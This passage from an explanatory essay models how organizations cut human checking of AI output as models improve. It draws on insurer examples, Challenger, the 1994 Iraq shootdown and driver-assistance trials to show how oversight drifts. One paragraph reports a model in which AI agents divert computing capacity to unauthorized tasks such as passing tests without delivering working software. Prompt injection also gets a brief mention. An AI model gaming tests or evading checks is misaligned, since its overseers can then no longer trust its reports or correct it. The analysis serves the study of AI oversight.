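where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a measures how productive the checking is. With a = 0.5, each minute finds about 39% of the errors still in the letters. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of function and trace it to the theory of random search. Research on factory inspection takes a similar approach. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection*, for example, derives the chance of finding a defect within a given time and the most economical moment to stop looking.

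If L is the loss per missed error, the insurer's expected cost per letter is

cost = L × p × e^(−am) + c × m

Another minute is worth buying as long as it prevents more than c of expected loss. Differentiating with respect to m and setting the result to zero gives

p × e^(−am) = c / (aL)

The left side is the residual error rate. The right side does not contain p, so the insurer's best choice leaves the same share of letters wrong however good the model is. The model error rate affects only how long it takes to get there:

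m = ln(aLp / c) / a

The figures below assume that a minute of checking costs $1. The last column adds the cost of checking to the expected loss, whoever bears it.

| Situation | Minutes per letter | Residual error rate | Total cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 7.8 | 0.02% | $9.82 |
| p = 0.1% | 3.2 | 0.02% | $5.22 |
| p = 0.01% | 0 | 0.01% | $1.00 |
| p = 1%, insurer bears a tenth of the loss | 3.2 | 0.2% | $23.22 |
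| p = 1%, insurer believes p is 0.1% | 3.2 | 0.2% | $23.22 |
| p = 1%, both of these | 0 | 1% | $100.00 |

When the model error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the insurer saves $4.60 per letter, all in checking time, but customers receive as many wrong letters as before. The offset is 100%, as it was under Lijo's rule for when a checker should stop. Here too, customers benefit only once p falls below the residual error rate, at which point the insurer stops checking.

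The residual error rate rises tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%, if the insurer bears only $1,000 of each $10,000 loss. It rises just as much if the insurer believes the model gets 0.1% of letters wrong when the true figure is 1%. If both are true, the insurer stops checking altogether and 1% of its letters go out wrong, fifty times the best rate.

The mistaken belief is the easier of these two problems to correct. With 3.2 minutes per letter, reviewers catch 80% of errors. An insurer that believes p is 0.1% would expect them to catch 8 errors in 10,000 letters, but they would catch 80, so the budget holder could see that something was wrong. An insurer that had stopped checking would get no such warning. A warning also would not help an insurer that bears a tenth of the loss, because it is not mistaken about its own costs.

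Individuals seem to make a similar calculation when they search for a visual target. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared and what people gained or lost by finding or missing it. People found rarer targets less often, but they maximized their expected reward once the analysis allowed for how they perceived the payoffs. Some apparent inattention to rare errors may therefore be a sensible response to the rewards.

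A better model leaves the residual error rate unchanged only if *a* stays the same. If the better model's remaining errors are harder to find, so that *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the best residual error rate doubles to 0.04%. The insurer would spend 3.7 minutes on each letter, instead of 3.2 if *a* had stayed at 0.5, and still let through twice as many errors as with the old model.

### Why layers of defence are usually substitutes

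In the budget model, one more minute of checking prevents an expected loss of aLp × e^(−am). At 7.8 minutes per letter, that loss is $1 with the old AI model and $0.10 with the better one, so model quality and checking are substitutes.

To state the test formally, let q = 1 − p stand for the quality of the model and E for the expected loss per letter. Then

∂²E / ∂m∂q = aL × e^(−am)

The sign is always positive in this model, so the safeguards are substitutes, meaning checking reduces the loss by less when the AI model is better. They would be complements if the sign were negative.

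Independent layers of defence can be substitutes, even though people often call them complementary because one layer catches what another misses. Suppose 1,000 wrong letters a year reach the insurer's clerks, who catch 900 of them, or 90%. If the insurer installs an automatic check that also catches 90%, only 100 wrong letters reach the clerks, who stop 90. The clerks are as good at their job as before, but their work now prevents a tenth as much harm. A strict limit on errors might still require both layers. If the automatic check and the clerks tend to miss the same errors, the clerks will stop fewer than 90, which makes the two even closer substitutes.

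AI accuracy and user effort are also substitutes at the margin in Obidzinski and Oytana's model of AI advice. They describe the AI's prediction and the user's judgment as complementary because the two answer different questions. For instance, the AI predicts whether a patient is ill, while the doctor works out whether treatment would help someone who is. But in their model the doctor's effort prevents harm only when the AI has wrongly predicted illness, so the doctor makes less effort as the AI becomes more accurate.

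Safeguards are complements when neither works without the other. Suppose reviewers notice half of all errors and have the authority to stop half of those. Giving them full authority would stop another 25 errors in every 100. If they noticed 90% of errors, the same change would stop another 45. An organization that spends money on better detection therefore has more reason to give reviewers the authority to act on what they find.

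### When better models get higher-stakes work

The test so far assumes that an organization keeps using the model in the same way, which is rarely true. Checking a letter becomes more valuable if the cost of an error rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If the insurer cuts p from 1% to 0.1% and moves the model to claims where an error costs $200,000, another minute at the old level of checking is worth $2 instead of $1. Better models and checking are then complements, but only because the insurer changed how it uses the model.

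As long as checking is worth its cost and the insurer bears the whole loss, the best budget keeps the expected loss per letter at c/a, or $2, whatever the stakes. For claims where an error costs $100,000, the insurer should pay for 7.8 minutes of checking with the better model, the same as it did with the old model on $10,000 claims, and the residual error rate should fall to 0.002%. The insurer may spend too little if it sets its budget when the new model arrives and later moves to claims with higher stakes. If it keeps the 3.2 minutes that suited $10,000 claims, the expected loss per letter on $100,000 claims rises to $20.

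Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attack. A breach does more damage if the firm has given the AI more authority, meaning access to data and permission to act, and Choi assumes that more capable systems get proportionally more. If θ is the system's capability and λ measures how costly breaches are for the firm, the best amount of security spending for each unit of AI deployed is

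√(λθ) − 1

The firm should spend nothing on security when λθ is 1 or less. When λ is 2, doubling capability from 2 to 4 raises the optimal spending per unit from 1 to 1.83, so capability and security are complements here. The extra spending lowers the chance of a breach in the part of the firm exposed by AI from 50% to 35%, but it does not fully compensate for the added authority, and the expected loss per unit deployed rises by about 41%.

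The firm may also use a better system less. With λ = 2 and the other settings Choi uses for healthcare, the best level of deployment falls from 1.5 to 1.0 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then recovers to 1.34 when capability reaches 4. The firm becomes more cautious at first because it bears the cost of its own breaches and considers that cost when deciding how much to deploy.

Choi's model covers only one side of the question because it treats a more capable system as more productive and more dangerous, but no less likely to go wrong. Adding an error rate that falls with capability would give the firm a reason to spend less. If the firm gives each system only the access its task requires, damage no longer depends on capability, and neither does the best security spending per unit.

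### Making each minute of review count for more

An AI model can also make review more productive by indicating which of its outputs are likely to be wrong. In the budget model, doubling a from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best checking time at p = 1% from 7.8 minutes to 4.6 and halves the residual error rate to 0.01%. Lowering p saved time but did not reduce the residual error rate, so customers gain more from a model whose errors are easier to find than from one that makes fewer errors, at least while the insurer still checks.

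Productive review also remains worthwhile for longer as the error rate falls. At p = 0.015%, the insurer would not check letters at all if a = 0.5, but would spend about 25 seconds on each if a = 1. Easier checking therefore makes the first minute of review more valuable and later minutes less valuable, once reviewers have found most of the errors.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much checking a confidence signal saves. He tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting terms from fund documents and checking that accounts reconcile. A reviewer would check the answers with the lowest stated confidence first and stop once no more than 1% of all answers were expected to still be wrong. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

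When the models didn't state their confidence, reviewers had to check everything. When the models had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share they had to check fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The models were slightly less accurate than before (94.8% compared with 96.2%), so the saving came from reviewers knowing what to check.

The signal was weak, however, scoring 0.63 on average and 0.52 for summaries of real filings, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the documents were also synthetic and cleaner than real ones. A new model makes review more productive in this way only if its stated confidence is at least as reliable as the old model's.

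An organization can also use the results of its checks to choose what to check next. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm that does this when a fixed amount of human checking must be divided among many tasks and nobody knows in advance where the AI is reliable.

Faster review does not always catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and were more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A budget holder who saw only the gains in speed and confidence might cut oversight spending too far.

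Review can also improve the model if engineers use the errors that reviewers find to correct it. Suppose each error caught prevents $10,000 of future losses as well as the immediate $10,000. The insurer should then check as if L were $20,000, spending 9.2 minutes per letter at p = 1% and 4.6 at p = 0.1%. It checks more at both error rates, but still less with the better model. A better model would call for more checking only if each correction became more valuable as the model improved, perhaps because the model was handling far more cases. Review more clearly makes spending on model correction more effective, because it gives engineers a list of the model's mistakes.

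### When output outgrows review capacity

In the budget model, the insurer can buy as many minutes of review as it wants. In practice, trained reviewers are scarce, and a better AI model may produce work faster than an organization can hire people to check it.

Suppose the old model drafts 1,000 house-fire letters a month, and clerks spend 7.8 minutes checking each. The insurer replaces it with a model that makes a tenth as many errors per letter and uses it for 10,000 letters a month, but keeps the same clerks, who now have 47 seconds per letter. The number of wrong letters they miss rises from 0.2 to 6.8 a month. Another minute of checking would prevent $3.38 of expected loss, compared with $0.10 if the number of letters had stayed the same. The insurer should now spend 3.2 minutes on each letter, less than half as long as with the old model, but quadruple total checking time from 130 to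 536 hours a month.

A simple formula in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives the share of outputs an organization can check when its human capacity is fixed:

share checked = s + (1 − s) × capacity / human load

Here s is the share of checking that machines can do, and the human load is the work left for people if every output is to be checked. If s is 0.2 and human capacity covers half the human load, the organization can check 60% of its outputs. If volume then doubles and human capacity stays the same, it can check 40%.

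Naito asks how long reviewers can keep up when their workload (the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes) grows by a constant percentage each year. If reviewers could handle twice their present workload, a workload growing 30% a year would exceed their capacity after 2.6 years. Hiring another 10% of the original staff each year would delay this to about 3.9 years, while cutting the growth rate to 15% without hiring would delay it to about 5 years. Hiring prevents the overload only if capacity grows by at least as large a percentage as the workload.

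Naito's argument applies to institutions that must accept whatever outsiders send them, such as patent offices, courts and journals. The Japan Patent Office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, an increase that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites evidence that when a promotion gives US patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. But Naito has not measured how quickly reviewers' workload is growing, and an insurer that decides how many letters to give the model can avoid the problem by increasing that number more slowly.

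Competition may make this difficult. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly while the cost of verifying the work is rising, because experts are scarce and mistakes in long tasks take time to appear. It predicts that firms will deploy AI without verification rather than wait for people to catch up. In the budget model, raising the cost of checking from $1 to $3 a minute triples the lowest achievable residual error rate to 0.06%, and a better model would reduce that rate only if its own error rate were below 0.06%.

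*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) expects companies that write software with AI to redesign their checks instead of hiring ever more reviewers. They would automate the checks on low-risk changes and reserve people's attention for the dangerous ones. This raises s in the formula for the share checked. Whether it also keeps the detection rate up depends on how well the organization can tell which changes are dangerous.

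### When someone else bears the loss

A checking budget that is best for the insurer can be far from best for its customers. At p = 1%, an insurer that bears a tenth of the loss saves about $4.60 per letter on checking but adds $18 of expected loss, nearly all of which falls on others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about individual reviewers, for whom a shallow look is rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

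In Choi's example based on financial services, a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. The firm deploys 1.84 units of AI and spends 0.58 per unit on security. If it counted the whole loss, it would deploy only 0.53 units and spend 1.24 per unit on security. A regulator that could limit deployment but not make the firm spend more on security would want an even lower limit, of 0.26 units. A regulator might therefore prefer to require better controls, though these figures are illustrative and not estimates for real banks.

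Making the insurer pay for all the harm it causes would bring its residual error rate back to 0.02%. Obidzinski and Oytana reach a similar conclusion about AI advice. In their model, a monopoly sells an AI to a user whose decisions can harm other people. If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make the user fully liable. The user then takes the right amount of care, and the monopoly still has a reason to build an accurate AI because the user will pay more for it.

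The case for full user liability weakens when users overestimate the AI. They take too little care, and the maker may spend too much or too little on accuracy, depending on how strongly users respond to improvements. Having the maker share liability can help, sometimes because the maker then builds a less accurate AI and users become more careful. But it also gives users less to lose, so it can help or hurt overall.

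Overestimating an AI's accuracy by a given amount matters more as the AI gets better. A user who thinks an AI is right 90.5% of the time when the true figure is 90% underestimates its error rate by one-twentieth. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same half-point overestimate leads the user to underestimate its error rate by half.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that firms do not necessarily buy too little oversight when others bear part of the loss, contrary to the usual expectation. In the paper's model of a whole economy, AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners did not authorize, such as passing tests without delivering working software. The more they divert, the more likely a loss is to hit every firm. Owners can pay for verification, which makes diversion less rewarding for the agents.

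If every firm buys more verification, agents do more useful work, firms compete for the same employees, and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. Firms would therefore buy slightly too much verification if there were no shared risk, but with that risk they may buy too much or too little. Pinter gets a clearer result for how firms divide their money. Moving a small amount from AI capacity to verification leaves useful output about the same and reduces both diversion and the shared risk, so people are better off. On this account, a rule about how much a firm spends on oversight relative to AI is better justified than a rule that it should spend more on oversight.

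### What organizations spend

There is little evidence on how oversight budgets change when models improve. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the resulting work, but this does not show how their spending changes at the next upgrade. Ahuja notes that organizations could measure the share of output people still have to check, but rarely do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that practitioners report large volumes of AI-written code passing through human approval, but these volumes do not measure how deeply anyone reviewed the code or whether the review changed any decisions.

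Security surveys suggest that controls are weak. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed and only 22% applied access controls consistently. In IBM's 2025 figures, 97% of the organizations that reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. Each survey covers a single point in time. Choi says that no existing dataset records how much authority organizations give AI systems at different levels of capability, which is the data needed to test the model.

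A protocol from Santander AI Lab shows how planners can assume substitution before anyone has measured it. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue that ordinary calculations of the return on automation leave out the value of people who can take over when a system fails. Their protocol scores each job on several risks from 0 to 1 and keeps the human role if the score for lost resilience reaches 0.70. Its projections lower that score by 0.02 a year because "AI reliability improves".

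A job that scores 0.75 today would therefore stay with a person, but its projected score after three years is 0.69, low enough to pass. The protocol raises the scores for lost knowledge and regulatory exposure over the same period, so another test might still protect the job. The numbers come from the laboratory's experts and are not the bank's official policy. The assumption is questionable because a more reliable AI's failures, though less frequent, may be harder to recover from if the people who could have taken over have lost practice or left.

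Better spending data would also be easy to misread. A company that expands as the insurer did could spend a record amount on oversight while its reviewers read less and less of each case. To judge how vigilant an organization is, an outsider would need its review hours, number of cases and an audited count of missed errors, both before and after an upgrade. No published study appears to have tracked all three.

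## How shortcuts become normal practice over time

When a manager cuts the checking budget after an upgrade, an auditor can find the decision and ask why. Organizations also lose safeguards through a long series of small changes that each seem reasonable to the people making them. Much of what researchers know about this comes from two American disasters: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and a 1994 incident in which US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

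### Challenger and the widening standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because nothing bad has followed. Her best-known case concerns the rubber seals, called O-rings, on Challenger's booster rockets. Two O-rings sealed each joint between a rocket's steel sections, the second as a backup for the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. The dates below come from *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

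| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring on the second flight | Flew again without raising it at the top-level readiness review |
| 1982 to March 1983 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint was under pressure | Waived its rule requiring a backup, days before the next launch |
| February to March 1984 | Two main rings had eroded on the tenth flight | Accepted some erosion, since calculations put the maximum at 0.090 inches |
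| January to February 1985 | Gas had passed main rings on the coldest flight so far, and heat had reached a backup ring | Kept flying, after its contractor called the condition "not desirable but . . . acceptable" |
| June to July 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had begun to erode | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

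In January 1986, Challenger took off with its joints at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. A joint leaked, and all seven people on board died.

The 1984 episode shows the whole cycle. Inspectors found damage that the design did not allow for. Engineers calculated how bad it could get, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. The next flight came back safely, with some further erosion. From then on NASA expected erosion, and reviewers asked whether new damage fell within what the project manager called "our experience base", which grew with each flight that survived worse damage.

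The damage found in June 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum, which should have discredited the calculation. NASA concluded instead that an earlier leak test had been too gentle to reveal a bad seal, so it adopted the stronger test already used on other joints and kept flying. That test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, which let hot gas through. NASA and the contractor both knew that the joints between rocket sections had shown damage only once in the first nine flights, when the tests were gentler, and on more than half of flights with the stronger test.

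In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why people did not see these signs as warnings at the time. After a flight with damage, the next often had little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some damage arose in conditions so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Once damage had appeared often enough, people took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

Managers and engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and Vaughan argues that this reassured them further, because they thought they had done everything possible. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she insists that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", since engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, used the same image in *Personal Observations on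 Reliability of Shuttle*, where he wrote that surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The two accounts are compatible, because the people Vaughan describes sincerely believed it was safe to fly but, as Feynman shows, had poor grounds for believing it.

Feynman found that NASA had loosened the rules for the shuttle's main engines in the same way. At first, NASA would certify the engines for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. Then some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that figure would have preserved the safety margin, but NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. NASA justified this by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, although two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials argued that only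 a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

The top-level reviewers didn't correct any of this because they depended on the project teams for their information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the seals, but the problem reached those responsible for oversight already labelled as an acceptable risk. A board has the same weakness if it oversees an AI model using only figures from the team that runs it.

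After Challenger, NASA hired more safety staff and tracked anomalies more closely. Then budgets shrank, and successful missions made it seem reasonable to cut safety staff again. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam strikes were another problem that NASA had seen many times and learned to accept.

### Practical drift over northern Iraq

NASA changed its standard openly, in meetings with minutes, whereas before the 1994 shootdown people stopped following written rules that stayed much the same. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook called this slow separation of everyday local practice from written procedure "practical drift."

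The helicopters, two Black Hawks, were carrying officials through a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies patrolled. A radar plane with a crew of air traffic controllers was supposed to keep track of every aircraft. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe several ways in which practice had moved away from the plan:

- Fighters had to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered it. Because helicopters flew to a town just inside the border so often, commanders had made an exception for them, but the fighter pilots didn't know about it.
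- One controller should have handed aircraft over to another at the border. Crews kept helicopters with the first controller, probably because two handovers for such a short visit seemed a waste of time.
- When the mission changed in 1991, commanders abolished the job of coordinating helicopters with the air force and left the operations plan as it was.

These arrangements worked as long as the helicopters stayed near the border. On 14 April 1994 they flew deep into the zone. The controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there, and two fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi aircraft.

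Snook divided the process into four stages. In the "designed" stage, planners write rules for an operation whose parts depend closely on one another. In the "engineered" stage, units begin working under those rules, but they hardly affect each other on an ordinary day, so the rules seem needlessly strict. In the "applied" stage, each unit adapts to its own tasks, and newcomers learn the adapted practice as the normal one. In the "failed" stage, events make the units depend on each other again, but each assumes the others still follow the original rules. According to ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an organization is most likely to suffer a serious event in this last stage.

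Other researchers dispute parts of Snook's account. He attributed the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, but Leveson and colleagues note that controllers normally kept the helicopters instead of handing them over, even when every terminal worked. They also found that nobody had written a procedure for controlling helicopters in the zone, so crews were partly filling a gap rather than abandoning a rule. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Ladkin (2025) calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless". The stages are still a useful description, because Leveson and colleagues also conclude that accepted practice had moved away from specified procedure and seemed safe until the helicopters did something different.

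An auditor who compares work with the written procedure will discover practical drift. But NASA would have passed the same audit, because its written standard had changed along with its practice. To find normalization of deviance, the auditor has to compare today's standard with the original one and ask what evidence justified each change.

### The pressure towards the limit

Vaughan and Snook describe how standards and practices shift, and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why they tend to shift towards danger. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures everyday work as movement within a space that has three limits. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first limit, staff cannot bear the workload beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

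People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers encourage those that save money, and staff keep those that save effort. Both pressures push work away from the first two limits and towards the third. A safety campaign can counter this, but only while it lasts.

An organization with several safeguards may not notice how close it has come to the third limit, because when one safeguard lapses, the others usually prevent an accident. At the insurer, a clerk might skim letters because an automatic check follows, while an engineer loosens the automatic check because a clerk reads every letter. Each shortcut is safe only if the other person hasn't taken one. Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in different parts of the business had each economized without seeing the whole system. He concluded that when defences have weakened this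 much, removing one trigger for an accident only leaves another to set it off.

Drift differs from risk compensation because it can happen without any safety gain. A driver who brakes later because the brakes are better is using an improvement they have noticed. But NASA loosened its standard for the seals when they were performing worse, and safer flying was not the reason the radar crews dropped the handover. Drift also doesn't require anyone to decide to accept more risk. Timing helps tell the two apart, because risk compensation should follow an upgrade that people notice, whereas drift can continue through any quiet period. They can also combine, and Rasmussen expected people to use up a wider safety margin by adapting to it.

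### What a run without failures proves

A better AI model feeds drift by making the quiet periods longer. Suppose the insurer's model makes a serious error, such as refusing a valid house-fire claim, in one letter in 10,000. The insurer stops doing a second check that would have caught it. The chance that the next 1,000 letters contain no serious error is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

About nine times in ten, the manager will see 1,000 letters go out without a serious problem and may conclude that the check was unnecessary. With an older model that made a serious error in one letter in 1,000, the chance of this would have been only 37%, and the insurer would probably have learned within a month that dropping the check was a mistake.

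The clean run is only weak evidence of safety. If the manager starts out thinking the true rate of serious errors is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, 1,000 clean letters should lower the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to 48%, and 10,000 should lower it to 29%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 letters in a row without a serious error, and would have to be sure it had not overlooked one.

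NASA's managers made the same mistake with far fewer cases. They put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Before Challenger, 24 flights had returned safely. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the record was only weak evidence against their estimate. Feynman added that a system with a fairly high failure rate usually gives warnings in the form of near failures, as the shuttle had. At the insurer, the equivalent of a near failure is a serious error that the last check catches, so removing that check removes the warnings as well as the protection.

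The larger danger comes from repeating the inference. Suppose the insurer sends 3,000 letters a quarter through four independent checks, each of which catches half of the serious errors that reach it. The manager drops one check after every quarter without a serious failure. The old model makes a serious error in one in 1,000 letters, and the better model in one in 10,000.

| Quarter | Checks in place | Chance of no serious failure, old model | Chance of no serious failure, better model |
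|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 83% | 98% |
| 2 | 3 | 69% | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 47% | 93% |
| 4 | 1 | 22% | 86% |
| All four quarters | – | 6% | 75% |

With the old model, a failure would almost certainly interrupt the manager before all four checks were gone. With the better model, there is a 75% chance that the insurer drops all four without a serious failure. One letter in 10,000 then goes out with a serious error, compared with one in 16,000 under the old model with all four checks. The offset is 167%, even though the manager never intended to trade a safety gain for fewer checks and may not know that the model improved.

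Real managers are rarely this mechanical, and a manager who knew the model's error rate might be right to drop some checks. The example assumes a manager who treats each quarter without incident as proof that the dropped checks weren't needed, and who never measures what the remaining checks catch.

### Drift in a long-running AI deployment

Writers began applying these ideas to AI models in some detail in 2025 and 2026, mostly by analogy with earlier accidents. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in an essay that companies were normalizing deviance in how they handled prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay and worried that nobody would care about the weakness until an attack caused headline-grabbing economic harm. By the following May, he had stopped reviewing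 every line his own coding agents wrote, so knowing about drift may not keep a person from drifting.

In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) describes a hypothetical team that uses a language model to draft messages to customers. At first the team edits every draft against a mental checklist of the model's usual mistakes. After a run without major problems, the team edits more lightly and checks for fewer mistakes, until a message goes out with a promise the company can't keep. Managers then blame the team for careless proofreading. The example illustrates how a known pattern might play out, but it is not evidence of how often it does.

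Better-documented cases come from physical systems, such as Uber's self-driving test programme, which cut its safety operators from two per car to one before a fatal crash in 2018. For office work, the likely course of drift toward shortcuts has to be inferred from older accidents.

At the insurer, the shortcut might begin when a busy week forces the clerks to read a sample of letters instead of all of them. No complaints follow, so the clerks feel justified in reading a smaller sample the next time they are busy, and after a year a new clerk learns that sampling is the procedure. If the manager compares each sample only with the previous one, no single reduction looks large. NASA's engineers likewise judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted.

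People also learn to ignore warnings. If an automatic check flags 50 letters a day and nearly all of them are correct, people start dismissing its flags, much as those who approve an agent's actions all day may stop reading the requests. Someone eventually raises the threshold or mutes the alert. Feynman described shuttle temperature sensors that sometimes failed. NASA was still using them 18 months later, and they were still failing. It finally had to call off a launch when two of them failed at once.

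Exceptions last because they continue until someone decides to end them. The insurer might let the model settle small claims without review during a flood and never withdraw the permission. The people who rely on the old rule may not hear of the exception, as the fighter pilots did not. A fraud team that believes a clerk has seen every claim will look for different things than it would if it knew that small claims were going unreviewed.

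A model can also change while the evidence for its safety stays the same. If the insurer tested the model in January and the vendor has replaced it three times since, the January results describe a model that is no longer in use. Of the 12,000 letters without a serious failure, perhaps only the last 1,000 came from the current version, too few to show much about its safety. The allied commanders in Iraq did something similar when they reorganized their staff and kept the 1991 plan.

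Finally, the insurer may replace the clerk with a second AI model. The procedure still includes a check, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains that two models with similar training tend to miss the same things. It proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. Suppose the insurer's model gets 2% of letters wrong and the checker misses 20% of planted errors. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, 4 wrong letters per thousand would go out. If the ratio is 3, the checker misses 60% of the first model's errors and 12 go out. The paper cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so this substitution may get riskier as both models improve.

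### Telling drift from useful adaptation

All these accounts work backwards from an accident, which makes drift look more obvious than it was. Investigators of the 1994 shootdown identified over 130 mistakes. Rasmussen would have expected them to find many, because people at work almost never follow rules exactly. When civil servants want to strike while staying at work, they follow every rule exactly, which slows the work down. *Rasmussen and practical drift* adds that written procedures are always incomplete, so staff sometimes have to depart from them to do the job.

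Many of the same adaptations keep systems working. Allspaw argues that engineers' private rules for handling AI output, such as never letting an agent change login code, are often the only thing preventing many more failures. Before the shootdown, the leader of an F-16 squadron obtained the helicopters' flight schedules, which nobody had arranged for him to receive, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. This made his squadron safer. But the commander of the whole operation flew with that squadron, saw the schedules at its briefings and assumed that every squadron had them, when the F-15 pilots who fired did not.

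The sample of cases is also badly skewed, because researchers study organizations that relaxed a rule and then had a disaster, but seldom those that relaxed one without harm. Vaughan makes a similar point about NASA's reforms after Challenger. Once Columbia was lost, people overlooked the mistakes those reforms had prevented. Without knowing how many organizations drift harmlessly, nobody can say how much a given shortcut raises the risk of an accident.

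Feynman's report contains one useful comparison within NASA. The agency's flight software, over 250,000 lines long, showed no sign of declining standards. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and the programmers treated any error found at that stage as serious, although only about six had ever turned up. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because the software was so mature. Feynman objected that a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another, and said NASA should save money by making fewer changes. The comparison is only suggestive, since software is easier to test than a rocket joint, but it shows that schedule pressure and a good record do not always lower standards.

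Some signs of drift are visible before an accident. One is that an organization exceeds a limit it set, then changes the limit or its explanation instead of stopping. NASA did this in June 1985, seven months before the Challenger accident. In July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, warned in writing that the problem could lead to deaths. Close calls are another sign. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that allied fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and a week before it, commanders called a meeting about undisciplined flying.

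It also matters whether the people who depend on a step know that it has been dropped. If a clerk tells the fraud team that he is skipping a check, he has changed the procedure openly, and others can adjust or object. Otherwise they keep relying on a check that no longer happens.

These signs also come from accidents, so they may be just as common where nothing goes wrong. Rasmussen's advice avoids some of this difficulty because he recommends making the limit of safe operation visible to the people working near it, instead of forbidding every departure from the rules. For the insurer, that would mean knowing how many errors the remaining checks miss. Bringing back a dropped check for a random set of letters would show whether it still catches common errors. It would reveal little about serious ones, because at a rate of one in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 letters has about a 90% chance of containing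 none. The insurer would have to plant serious errors to test whether the check catches them.

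## Driver assistance and self-driving tests

Many new cars can steer, stay in their lane and adjust their speed, as long as the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. The driver is like a clerk who checks letters written by an AI model, but has only seconds to catch an error. Cameras in the cabin can record how much attention the driver pays, which makes cars a good place to study vigilance outside the laboratory.

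### Distraction in a Volvo trial

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, ran two studies of partial automation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. Analysts used video to measure how much of their highway driving time people spent on distractions such as eating, grooming and handling a phone.

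Volvo dealers updated the software twice while the study was running. The first update kept the automatic steering working in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels and curves. The second added more insistent warnings for drivers who took their hands off the wheel. Ten people drove before either update, ten between the two, and nine after both.

| Time spent on distractions | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
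|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After the first update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, people in the first two groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. The third group was distracted over 30% of the time with Pilot Assist from the start.

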